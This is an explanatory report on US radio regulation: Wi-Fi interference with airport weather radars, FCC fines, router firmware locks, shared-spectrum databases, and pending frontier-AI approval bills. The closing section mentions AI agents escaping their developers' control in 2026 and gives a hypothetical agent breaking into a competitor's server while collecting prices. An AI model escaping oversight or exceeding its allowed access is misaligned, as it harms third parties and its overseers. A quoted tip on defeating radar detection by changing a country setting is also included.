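The team continued its tests at a laboratory in Colorado and with an FAA test radar in Oklahoma City. The second part of *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2011) reports how often each device in the laboratory detected the FCC's test signal and three simulated weather radar signals with different intervals between pulses.

| Device | FCC test signal | Short interval | Medium interval | Long interval |
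|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer A, Model 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Manufacturer A, Model 3 | 100% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Manufacturer A, Model 4 | 100% | 0% | 66% | 43% |
| Model 4 with revised software | 100% | 100% | 73% | 93% |
| Manufacturer C, Model 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Manufacturer F, Model 1 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Manufacturer G, Model 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Devices from two other manufacturers, D and E, passed less formal tests. All four devices from Manufacturers D to G also reliably detected the real radar in Oklahoma City. Several companies had therefore managed detection with the technology of the time.

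A device could pass the FCC's test without recognizing the weather radar it was meant to protect. Manufacturer A's devices passed but missed many realistic signals. The radar uses 24 different intervals between pulses, from 518 to 3,066 microseconds, and changes them as its antenna tilts, but the test used only one interval. The test also assumed that a device would receive isolated bursts as the radar's beam swept past. In San Juan, enough energy leaked from the sides and back of the antenna that pulses reached one rooftop continuously.

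**Changes after approval.** Manufacturer C's device had passed the FCC's test, but the unit in the laboratory ran a later version of its firmware (built-in software). The update had apparently broken the radar detection, yet the device still carried its original approval number. The company supplied another update after the FCC contacted it, and the device then detected all 24 simulated radar signals. The manufacturer could therefore change the product after approval by releasing new software.

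A device cannot detect a radar pulse while it is transmitting. Some models let the operator choose how much time the device spends listening, and the FCC tested them with that share set to 55 percent. At that setting, Manufacturer A's Model 2 could hear an average of about ten of the test signal's 18 pulses, and it detected every burst. The user manual suggested only 25 percent, which leaves four or five pulses, and at that setting the detection rate fell to 40 percent, too low to pass the FCC's test. At the lowest setting, 5 percent, the device detected nothing.

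These failures involved approved products that nobody had tampered with. They differ from the case of Manufacturer B, whose device had an illegal off switch, and from later cases in which operators disabled detection themselves.

Agencies and manufacturers worked out a better test together. The third part of *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2012) describes a version with at least 30 trials. Half use intervals picked at random from those the radar already uses, and the other half use random intervals from anywhere in the same range. The randomness was meant to protect the radar if the FAA changed its signals, and it also makes it harder to build a device that recognizes only the test. The FCC adopted a test of this kind in 2014, eight years after it approved the first device.

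### How far away a device could do harm

A radar antenna concentrates most of its power, and most of its sensitivity, in a narrow main beam. The weather radar's beam normally points at least 0.2 degrees above the horizon, so it rises with distance. The ground also curves away beneath it. On a smooth earth, the height of the beam in meters is roughly

h = 27 + 3.5d + d²/12.7

where d is the distance from the radar in kilometers and 27 meters is the height of the antenna. At 41 kilometers the beam is about 300 meters up. A device on a tower or hill at that height will be in the main beam during part of the radar's scan if it is any closer than that. For a device half as high, the distance is about 25 kilometers.

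Carroll and colleagues calculated that a device on the radar's own frequency and high enough to be in its main beam would have to be about 75 to 95 kilometers away to be harmless, which is usually beyond the horizon. A device only 30 meters up normally sits below the main beam, but it could still interfere from about 24 kilometers away through the less sensitive sides of the antenna.

Moving to another frequency reduces these distances sharply. For the outdoor equipment common in San Juan, a 30-megahertz gap cut the necessary distance to between 5 and 10 kilometers for a device mounted high up, and to less than 1 kilometer for one mounted low. Some equipment with wider channels needed up to 35 kilometers at the same gap, but such devices usually operate indoors at lower power.

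These cautious estimates assume that the device transmits at the maximum legal power and that harm begins when interference reaches about a sixth of the receiver's own noise. The NTIA chose that threshold as an example because the FAA had not set one.

Detection has another limit that better testing cannot remove. A transmitter always leaks a little energy into neighboring frequencies. When the radar and a Wi-Fi device operate 30 megahertz apart, the radar's pulses are too weak on the device's channel to trigger detection unless the device is within about 3.3 kilometers. A device farther away could follow every rule, detect nothing and still disturb the radar, because a radar receiver is much more sensitive than a Wi-Fi device.

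### Fines for internet providers

In July 2010 the FCC issued guidance for manufacturers and operators, and its Enforcement Bureau began to act against companies whose devices interfered with the radars. Agents often found the source quickly. On October 27, 2010, FCC and FAA staff traced a signal to a mountain site in Utah operated by Rapidwave, and the next day they confirmed that it was interfering with the Salt Lake City radar, according to TV Technology's *FAA Cites Unlicensed 5 GHz in Radar Interference Case*.

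Lung's *FCC Cites Utah Broadband for FAA Radar Interference* describes another case near the same airport. Agents found Utah Broadband devices with high-gain antennas that pushed their effective power above the legal limit. The company retuned the devices during the inspection, and the FCC proposed a $25,000 fine.

The largest proposed fine went to Towerstream, an internet provider for businesses. In 2009 the FCC told the company that it was interfering with radars at six airports serving the New York area, Chicago and Florida's east coast. Towerstream gave a detailed assurance that it had fixed the problem. According to TV Technology's *FCC issues forfeiture notice to Towerstream*, the company said it would put the radars' locations in a company database so that later network changes would not cause interference. Between August and October 2012 the FCC found new interference with the radars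 serving Kennedy, Fort Lauderdale and Miami airports.

In 2013 the FCC proposed a fine of $202,000 for 13 alleged violations. According to CommLawBlog, the FCC charged the company with operating seven devices without a license and causing interference through six of them. The proposed fine was the maximum of $16,000 for each of twelve violations and $10,000 for the other.

Towerstream ran lawful devices on frequencies where they caused interference, and did so again after a warning. The FCC did not accuse the company of using illegal equipment. CommLawBlog agreed that the FCC should punish this conduct but objected to the charge of operating without a license, as it did in the case of the CB operator John Hays.

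Three years later Towerstream settled for $40,000 and agreed to a monitoring program. Lazarus explains in *FCC Works its Will on the WISP, Part II* that the company would owe the other $162,000 if it broke the terms.

### The same radar, ten years later

On November 6, 2018, FCC staff found that Boom Solutions, an internet provider in Puerto Rico, was running two devices with radar detection turned off. The devices were interfering with the San Juan radar that the NTIA had studied in 2009. In August 2019 the FCC proposed fines of $25,000 each against Boom Solutions and two other local providers, Integra Wireless and WinPR. Next TV's *FCC Cites WISPs for Alleged Interference with Weather Systems* reports that $25,000 was the largest fine available for the offense. The FCC confirmed the fine against Boom Solutions in 2020, more than a year after the inspection. In a separate action, two more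 Puerto Rico companies faced fines of $25,000 over the same radar, according to News is My Business' *2 Puerto Rico co.'s face $25K fines from FCC*.

Operators have a reason to disable radar detection. When a device detects radar, or mistakes something else for it, the connection can drop while the device looks for a new channel, and customers complain. After the 2019 announcement, a Canadian operator wrote on a mailing list for network engineers that $25,000 seemed cheap compared with licensed spectrum. The operator added that most equipment could be made to ignore radar by setting its country to somewhere else, such as India. Hoppes (2019), in *FCC Takes Action Against WISPs That Interfered with FCC Weather Radar*, replied that the provider would also have to stop using the link.

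Enforcement had mixed results. Interfering devices were easier to find than CB users because they stayed in one place, usually outdoors and high up, and the radar display gave a rough direction. But energy leaking through the sides of the antenna could put a strip on the display far from the device's true direction. The San Juan investigation took two weeks of intensive work. Once agents reached a site, the operator could end the interference in minutes by changing a setting. Fines took months or years, and interference kept recurring, sometimes caused by companies the FCC had already warned.

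Neither the NTIA's reports nor the FCC's summary of the problem mentions an accident caused by the interference. Even so, the FCC called it "potentially life-threatening" in 2019 (Cullen, 2019, *FCC Dings Wireless ISPs Over Weather Radar Interference*). The lack of a known accident is reassuring but does not prove that the risk was small, because wind shear accidents are rare and a blacked-out strip matters only if dangerous weather is behind it. The NTIA also warned that interference too weak to show on the display might corrupt the radar's data without anyone noticing.

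### Locking the radio settings

Many of these problems came from software. A firmware update had broken radar detection in one model, and users of others could turn it off or choose the wrong country. In 2014 the FCC therefore required manufacturers to build 5 gigahertz devices so that nobody else could reprogram them to use frequencies, power levels or other radio settings that the FCC had not approved. Manufacturers also had to ensure that operators could not disable radar detection.

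The duty alarmed people who replace the software on their routers. Volunteers write open-source firmware, such as OpenWrt and DD-WRT, that runs on many commercial routers. It can add features and fix security flaws after the manufacturer stops issuing updates. It can also let users change the radio settings, just as people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

The rule covered only the radio, but the FCC went further in its first guidance. In March 2015 it asked manufacturers to explain how they protected devices against outside firmware "such as DD-WRT". Many readers took this as an instruction to block such software altogether. That summer the FCC proposed similar security requirements for a wider range of radio equipment, which added to the alarm.

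In October 2015 more than 260 network and security experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, sent the FCC a different plan, under which manufacturers would publish their source code and keep supplying security updates. They argued that insecure router software was a serious danger in itself and that locking out independent programmers would make it worse. The following month Julius Knapp, the FCC's chief engineer, wrote that the agency had never meant to ban open-source firmware. The FCC revised its guidance to ask only about changes that would take a device outside its approved radio limits.

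Some manufacturers still locked the whole router. In many inexpensive models, the same firmware runs the network features and the radio, so blocking all outside firmware is simpler than separating the two to protect only the radio. TP-Link, a large maker of home routers, did this in 2016 and told American customers that the FCC's rules were the reason.

Linksys, a competitor, kept one line of routers open to outside firmware by storing the radio settings separately, where new firmware could not change them. It did this only for models it marketed to open-source users and locked its other new routers. A company had to pay for the extra engineering, whereas a complete lock mostly hurt users who could no longer install outside firmware.

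The FCC's rule thus had a wider effect than its text required. The FCC specified what a device must prevent and let manufacturers choose the method, which is usually a sensible way to regulate technology. But manufacturers had a strong incentive to choose the cheapest method that would satisfy the FCC, even if it also blocked lawful uses. In the Puerto Rico cases, operators could still disable detection in 2018, although some of their equipment may have been older than the rule.

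### What the TP-Link settlement required

In August 2016 TP-Link settled with the FCC over a country setting in some of its 2.4 gigahertz routers that let American users exceed the approved power on certain channels. The company admitted this and agreed to pay $200,000. The violation did not involve weather radar, which uses other frequencies, or open-source firmware.

In the settlement, TP-Link also agreed to work with open-source programmers and chip makers on ways to let customers install other firmware on its 5 gigahertz routers while keeping the radio settings secure. The FCC said publicly that users were free to customize their routers as long as the radio stayed within its limits.

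The settlement committed TP-Link only to look for a solution. It did not require the company to unlock any particular model by a certain date, and it placed no duty on other manufacturers. The FCC had made clear that a complete lock was unnecessary, but its rules still allowed companies to block all outside firmware, and customers with fully locked routers gained no right to have them unlocked.

### Refusing approval as a ban

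Until recently, equipment authorization was mainly a check on how a device used the airwaves. In March 2026 the FCC used it to block new home routers because of where companies made them.

Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the FCC keeps a Covered List of communications equipment that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk. Other agencies decide what poses such a risk, and the FCC updates the list to match, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List* (2026) explains. On March 20, 2026, a group of federal agencies concluded that foreign-made consumer routers posed such a risk, and the FCC added them to the list three days later.

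The listing works as a ban because no company may import, advertise or sell a router without authorization, and equipment on the list cannot get it. The government therefore does not have to search shops or homes for prohibited devices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026) notes that companies make nearly all consumer routers abroad, so the listing covered almost every new model on the market.

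Router models that already had FCC authorization could stay on sale, because the listing stopped new authorizations without canceling old ones. People could also keep using the routers they owned, as DLA Piper's *FCC prohibits sale and authorization of foreign-made routers* (2026) points out. This avoided an immediate shortage but limited what the ban could do for security. The government justified the listing partly by citing attacks in which hackers had exploited weaknesses in home routers, but those attacks used routers that people already owned, which the listing left in place.

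A new version of an approved model needs its own authorization, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), so the ban can leave an older router on sale while blocking its replacement, even if the new one is more secure. Changing approved routers also became difficult, and the FCC had to grant a one-year waiver so that members of two industry associations could do so, according to Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*.

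The definition of "foreign-produced" is broad. Morrison Foerster explains that a router designed in the United States but assembled elsewhere counts as foreign. One assembled in the United States may also count if too many of its components come from abroad, though the law treats some off-the-shelf products differently. According to the headline of Hively (2026), no consumer Wi-Fi router is 100% American-made.

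The FCC took the same approach to foreign-made drones, which it listed in December 2025, and to power inverters and advanced robots, which it added in July 2026. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes this as a shift from specific high-risk suppliers to whole categories of foreign technology. *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) says the government appeared to be using the list instead of the Commerce Department's powers over risky technology imports.

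### Exemptions and costs

A router company can ask the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) for "conditional approval", but it must disclose its ownership and supply chain in detail. Netgear obtained an exemption, and ASUS followed in September 2026 with one that lasts until March 2028 (Oberoi, 2026, *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers*). TP-Link still had none at that point. Zyxel and EnGenius later won approval for specific products, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*.

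The government also had to narrow some other listings. Within two weeks of listing foreign drones, the FCC exempted some that the Department of War considered safe, and it later removed toy drones. In August 2026 the Department of War revised the definition of power inverters to leave out products it no longer considered a risk.

The router rule formally blocks nearly every new home router, but these exemptions let security agencies decide which companies may keep launching products, and for how long. Ordinary equipment authorization depends on measurements that a laboratory can repeat, such as power and frequency, while conditional approval depends on a judgment about a company's ownership and suppliers, which outsiders will find harder to check. The exemptions may reflect careful reviews that found some companies safe, or they may show that the original ban was too broad to enforce. The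 quick changes to the drone list suggest the second explanation, at least for drones.

There is little independent evidence on costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated in *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC's 2026 Covered List Regime* (2026) that the rules against foreign production would cost US firms about $4.4 billion over five years, and the whole regime up to $7.7 billion. Both figures combine routers with drones, inverters and robots, so neither gives the cost of the router ban alone. They are forecasts from a group whose members have an interest in looser rules, but the CCIA says that no government agency had made its own estimate.

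The CCIA's comparison of two versions of the policy is more useful than its totals. The CCIA calculates that it would save $4.3 billion to allow production in friendly countries while still barring production in adversary countries and equipment from companies on the list. If that is roughly right, most of the cost comes from excluding manufacturers in countries the United States does not regard as a threat.

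## Bands shared through databases: white spaces, CBRS and 6 GHz

Wi-Fi devices near airports had to detect whether a radar was in use, and some did so incorrectly. A device can instead send its location to an online database, which checks it against records of protected users and returns the channels and power levels the device may use there. The owner needs no individual license, but the device may not transmit without this reply.

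The FCC has applied the idea to unused television channels, to the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) at 3.5 gigahertz and to higher-power Wi-Fi at 6 gigahertz.

| | Television white spaces | CBRS | Standard-power 6 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has priority | Television stations, licensed microphones and other protected services | Federal radar and satellite users, then holders of priority licenses | Microwave links and other licensed services |
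| What the device reports | Its location | Its registration details and location | Its location |
| How permission ends | The channel is missing from the list at the next check | The coordinator orders the device off the channel | The coordinator no longer lists the channel |

The speed of withdrawal matters more in some bands than in others. Television towers and microwave links rarely move, but a Navy ship with a powerful radar can sail into range of devices that are already transmitting.

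### Light registration at 3650 megahertz

The FCC had earlier tried registration without a system to assign channels. In 2005 it opened the frequencies from 3650 to 3700 megahertz to wireless internet providers, the case Brito later used to argue against the spectrum commons. According to *Evaluating the CBRS Experiment* (Berry, Hazlett and colleagues, 2023), operators shared the frequencies, had to register their stations' locations, and had to use equipment that followed a procedure for taking turns on a busy channel. Intel and the equipment maker Alvarion objected and asked for exclusive licenses in at least the 50 largest markets.

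The FCC predicted rapid deployment, but fixed wireless services grew modestly, from about 200,000 subscribers nationwide in 2005 to 1.2 million in 2016. Over the same period, mobile broadband grew from nothing to about 270 million.

That comparison puts the 3650 band at a disadvantage, because mobile carriers had far more spectrum and people can carry a phone anywhere. The figures show that the band did not produce a serious rival to the mobile networks, but not that exclusive licenses for the same 50 megahertz would have.

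### Empty television channels

For decades, the FCC left many of America's six-megahertz television channels empty in each area because older sets could not handle stations too close in frequency. Signals at these frequencies travel far and pass through walls well. In 2011 Werbach expected the gaps, known as white spaces, to create major opportunities for wireless broadband.

The FCC opened a proceeding on TV white spaces in 2004 and authorized unlicensed devices in 2008. The first device and database began operating in January 2012, according to Sports Video Group's *White Spaces Update* (2012).

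The FCC's *Unlicensed White Space Device Operations in the Television Bands* (2023) recounts a long argument over how quickly a device must give up a channel. Suppose a broadcaster registered its wireless microphones on a vacant channel for a football game. At first, devices had to check the database only once a day, so a nearby device could still be using the channel at kickoff. In 2015 the FCC required databases to notify devices of such changes without waiting for their next check. Companies objected that this was too burdensome, and the FCC suspended the requirement. In 2022 it dropped the requirement and instead required most devices to check every hour.

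Moving devices were harder to allow for. In 2010 the FCC refused Motorola's request for four-watt radios in vehicles, partly because a moving transmitter would be hard to find if it caused interference. In 2020 it allowed mobile devices of up to 16 watts in places where at least half the television channels were vacant. The database first confirms that a channel is free throughout a defined area. The device then checks its position at least every 60 seconds and must stop transmitting if it comes within 1.9 kilometers of the area's boundary.

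These safeguards depend on accurate records. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) complained that at times more than a third of the fixed devices in the database had false locations, according to TV Technology's *NAB Petitions FCC to Shut Down White Space Database*. Some appeared in empty fields and others in foreign countries. The database listed only 551 fixed devices, so the errors did not arise because there were too many entries to manage.

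Records of protected users had errors too. Many television stations changed channels when the FCC cleared part of their band for mobile carriers. Sports Video Group's *White Space Databases Fail To Keep Wireless Microphones Safe* (2019) includes a complaint that one database, which the FCC had once updated daily, showed none of these changes.

Some interference occurred. A source in Sports Video Group's *White Spaces Database Is Still ‘a Work in Progress’* (2018) blamed many of the cases on manufacturers demonstrating experimental equipment at their own events. In 2023 the FCC wrote that its method for calculating safe distances had worked reliably, but this is weak evidence because few devices were in use. NAB's *The (Hot) Airband Initiative* puts the national total at about 800 devices in 2017, almost ten years after the FCC first authorized them. NAB opposed the program, but its figure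 is in line with the database count.

### Three tiers at 3.5 gigahertz

A Spectrum Access System, which coordinates a CBRS network, must protect naval radars that move along the coast. When a network of sensors detects a radar's signal, the system sets up a protection zone and makes lower-ranking devices there stop using the affected frequencies. If an area with federal radars has no sensors, the system must keep commercial devices off those frequencies altogether.

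CBRS has 15 channels of 10 megahertz each. In any county, priority licenses can cover up to seven, which leaves at least eight for the free tier. *The Next Frontier in Spectrum Policy* (Calabrese and Dine, 2024) points out that free-tier users may also transmit on a priority channel where its holder has not yet started service. Under this approach, which the paper calls "use it or share it", a company that buys priority cannot keep others out of a channel by leaving it idle.

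The FCC first planned to offer more than 500,000 priority licenses, seven for each census tract, with three-year terms and no renewal. Under that plan, a factory could have bought rights to little more than its own site. T-Mobile objected that smaller license areas would create more borders across which neighbors could interfere with each other. It estimated that census tracts have about 1.47 million miles of borders nationwide, compared with 537,000 for counties. The FCC switched to county licenses with renewable ten-year terms. This reduced the number of neighbors who might have to bargain with each other, but a local user now had to bid for a whole county. The 2020 auction raised $4.5 billion and left about a tenth of the licenses unsold.

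Supporters had hoped sharing would be faster than moving existing users out. The NTIA recommended the CBRS band for broadband in 2010, and the first commercial devices started operating in 2019. The FCC had found that earlier reallocations took 6 to 13 years, so CBRS was no faster than usual. Some of that time went into designing the coordinators and sensors, so a second band of this kind might take less time.

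CBRS has attracted far more equipment than the white spaces did. NTIA's *Summary and Acknowledgements* counts 400,403 active devices on July 1, 2024, about three times as many as in April 2021, and finds at least one device in 82.7 percent of US counties. Lujan and Fischer (2026), two senators who support the current rules, give a later figure of more than 422,000 in a letter to the FCC. If the two counts are comparable, growth has slowed sharply.

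The senators compare their figure with the roughly 250,000 large cell sites in the whole US wireless industry. This comparison makes CBRS look more extensive than it is, because a low-power radio covers a much smaller area than a large cell site. Berry and colleagues also note that a device count does not measure traffic, connection speed or the number of users.

There is less evidence on interference. Calabrese and Dine call the sharing with military radar a success, but they work for a group that campaigns for more shared spectrum. Berry and colleagues treat how well existing users are protected as something to measure, and they mention a five-year federal project to collect the data.

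### Why CBRS grew and white spaces did not

Both systems relied on databases, so something else must explain the difference. One likely cause is the amount of spectrum. The free tier of CBRS has at least 80 megahertz in every county when no radar is active. By Shannon's formula, that much spectrum has more than 13 times the capacity of a single television channel at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

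White spaces also varied from place to place, so a manufacturer could not promise that its product would find a free channel in a given city. The crowded cities with the most customers had the fewest free channels, and because the FCC was preparing to sell part of the television band, it was unclear how many would remain. CBRS offered the same frequencies across the country, and the industry developed 4G and 5G equipment for them. A factory could build a private network with technology that mobile carriers had already proved.

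Money probably mattered as well. Calabrese and Dine acknowledge that database coordination is costly, and that several hundred thousand radios can support a few competing coordinators but a few hundred cannot. The FCC nevertheless approved many companies to run white space databases, and in 2019 Sports Video Group reported that databases had stopped operating.

### Wi-Fi among the microwave links

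In 2018 the FCC proposed opening 1,200 megahertz around 6 gigahertz to unlicensed devices, and it adopted the first rules in April 2020. Fixed microwave links already used the band. The FCC's *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2026) lists almost 54,000 call signs for these links, which help coordinate trains, control pipelines and manage electric grids. They also carry traffic between cell towers and wired networks.

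The FCC lets standard-power devices operate outdoors, but only in 850 of the 1,200 megahertz and only on channels that an automated coordinator lists for their location. Indoor routers may use the whole band without a coordinator, at about a quarter of the power. The FCC reasoned that walls and other obstacles would weaken the routers' signals enough to protect the links, which are almost all outdoors. It prohibited batteries, weatherproof cases and external antennas on these routers to discourage people from moving them outside.

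AT&T challenged the order in court. The court upheld most of it but sent back to the FCC the question of whether to reserve a small part of the band for licensed mobile use. The ruling gave the FCC legal support, but it did not confirm the agency's engineering predictions, because judges in such cases review whether an agency had good reasons for its decision.

In 2023 the FCC opened part of the 6 GHz band to very-low-power devices, which may transmit up to 25 milliwatts anywhere without a coordinator, and in 2024 it let them use the rest. In January 2026 it approved a new class of devices with ten times that power, which must determine their location and avoid certain frequencies inside exclusion zones around protected links.

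AT&T, electric utilities and public safety groups opposed the increase, arguing that existing devices already posed a worrying risk and that the FCC should observe them in real conditions before allowing more power. Apple, Broadcom and other technology companies relied on a computer simulation of 97,888 microwave links. In the simulation, an outdoor device at about half the new limit had a 0.00059 percent chance of pushing interference above a quarter of a link's own noise, even without exclusion zones.

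Such a small chance may still matter when there are many devices. If it applied separately to each of 10 million devices transmitting at once, about 59 would exceed the threshold. Exclusion zones should prevent many of those cases, and a link does not fail as soon as interference crosses the threshold. Westling warns that regulators who plan for the worst case can block useful services because of very unlikely events. Utilities can fairly reply that a national average is a poor guide to the risk for the one link that controls a pipeline.

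Field measurements would be better evidence than either argument. In the 2026 proceeding, the companies still relied on simulations, which AT&T still questioned. The FCC describes a "torrent" of new 6 gigahertz devices since 2020, and there has been no nationwide breakdown of microwave service. That counts against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't rule out occasional harm to particular links.

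The technology companies also told the FCC that location checks would require expensive new hardware and software, which manufacturers could not justify unless the devices were allowed much more power. The FCC allowed even more power than the companies had first requested. A company will accept the expense of asking permission if it gets something valuable in return, which a CB license never offered.

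### What a recall of permission needs

A coordinator can withdraw permission only from devices it knows about. CB operators were supposed to announce their call signs, and many didn't. A CBRS radio must register before it may transmit, so identification doesn't depend on the user being honest each time. The false locations in the white space database show that registration alone is not enough. Devices that find their own position help here, and the FCC requires professional installation for high-power CBRS equipment.

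The device also has to stay in contact with its coordinator. Checking in hourly is enough to protect a television station that changes channels once in several years, but not a ship's radar. Someone must also keep the coordinator running. CommScope, one of the first CBRS coordinators, stopped offering the service in 2022. Other coordinators remained, but a device with no working coordinator should lose its permission to transmit rather than continue under old instructions.

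Finally, a database works only if devices follow its instructions. The internet providers in Puerto Rico who switched off radar detection could also have defeated a database by altering their devices' software to ignore orders to stop. Equipment authorization and secure software therefore remain necessary.

Indoor 6 gigahertz routers never contact a coordinator, so the FCC cannot remotely order them off a channel. If walls block less of the signal than the FCC assumed, it can change the rules for new models, but it would have to deal with the routers already in people's homes one at a time.

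### Pressure to auction the shared bands

Companies tend to favor the type of access that suits their business, as ITIF's *Sharing Without Daring* (2024) explains. Mobile carriers want exclusive licenses for wide-area networks. Cable companies and firms with private networks often prefer coordinated sharing, and internet companies prefer unlicensed bands.

A budget law of July 2025 strengthened the carriers' position. It extended the FCC's power to hold auctions until September 2034 and set a target of 800 megahertz, at least 500 of it for full-power licensed use, according to TV Technology's *FCC Votes to Clear at Least 100MHz of Upper C-Band Spectrum*. The law did not exempt CBRS. Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026) reports that the FCC was also considering raising power limits in the band.

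Higher power would let carriers cover an area with fewer base stations, but it would also spread interference over a larger area, so fewer local networks would fit into the same channels. *Don't let big carriers wreck America's most innovative spectrum band* (Washington Examiner, 2026), which opposes the change, calculates that one major airport would lose nearly a third of its network capacity. Higher power would clearly reduce capacity for local networks, but the size of the loss depends on how the carriers would build their own.

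Keith (2026) reports in *FCC Adviser Says More Spectrum Auction NPRMs Coming Soon* that the FCC was preparing further auction proposals in September 2026. Britain's regulator, by contrast, planned to divide the upper part of the 6 GHz band between mobile networks and Wi-Fi, according to Blackman (2026) in *Spectrum supercycle*.

Free-tier users of CBRS have little legal protection against such changes. A priority licensee has a ten-year term and can expect renewal. A rural internet provider or a factory on the free tier may have spent just as much on equipment, but it has no channel of its own and no right to keep the current power limits.

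## Bills that would require government approval of frontier models

Several members of the US Congress have proposed bills that would bar developers from releasing a frontier model until the government had approved it, or at least had a chance to object. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. The check would be comparable to the one on CBRS radios, which may not transmit until a coordinator has cleared them.

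### From Altman's testimony to draft laws

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to wide attention in May 2023. He told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licenses of developers that broke safety standards.

Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, set out the reasoning in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that a model can develop dangerous abilities its developer didn't expect, and that a developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use. They also argued that these abilities can spread quickly, because others may copy, steal or download the model. The paper proposed safety standards, a duty to register with the government and report to it, and a way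 to enforce the standards, such as licensing or giving a supervisory agency the power to punish violations.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government soon came to worry more about overregulation, while a looser consensus formed around making developers publish their safety plans. Altman changed his position too, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI.

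A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test the largest models before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The idea gained support in the summer of 2026, after AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate asking for binding safety standards set by the government. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

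Other proposals appeared the same month. Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

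### Three bills on the table

By December, attention had turned to three bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
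|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organizations |
| What release depends on | Government approval | Meeting federal safety standards, with no order blocking the model | No order blocking the model |
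| Binding federal safety standards | The model needs approval in any case | Yes | No |

Only the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, would create a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so if the regulator did nothing, the model would stay unreleased. Under a power to block, the developer could release the model unless officials acted in time. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because a developer seeking approval has to satisfy the regulator that its model is safe enough, while officials using a power to block have to find a reason to stop the release.

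The SAFE draft comes close to requiring prior approval. Government evaluators would test a model before the company released it to the public or let its own staff use it, for example to write the code for its next model. Testing before internal use would let the government examine a dangerous system months before customers could use it, or one that the company never planned to sell. The model would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release.

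The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, regulate research. CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources that go into developing them, and it could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The radio rules included no similar power, since the FCC never tried to control how quickly engineers improved their equipment.

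Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to collect prices from the web, and the agent breaks into a competitor's server to get them. The competitor could seek damages from the developer even though nobody told the agent to break in. This liability applies after the harm occurs and doesn't require an inspector, but it helps only if the victim can trace the harm to a model and the developer can afford to pay.

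*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines a bill that would provide due process for developers, civil penalties for violations, and emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency authority would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed.

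### How the FRONTIER Act changed

Trahan's bill has been through three versions. In June 2026, she and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It relied on outside verifiers licensed by the government and set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the verifiers would threaten trade secrets. Critics on the other side objected that the draft would override state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

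Charlie Bullock, a lawyer writing for the legal research institute LawAI, thought Congress should reject the draft as written, but that a similar bill with stronger federal powers and less interference with state law would be an excellent first step.

In July the two representatives introduced a shorter version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists its main parts as transparency rules, independent audits, incident reports, an emergency power and a narrower override of state law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Representative Obernolte's office, quotes a supporter, Representative Scott Peters, praising the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork".

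Trahan's December revision, like the MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft, leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte had long wanted a federal law that overrides the states, so the revision removed the part of the bargain he cared about most. He is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican among the sponsors of the three bills.

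All three bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

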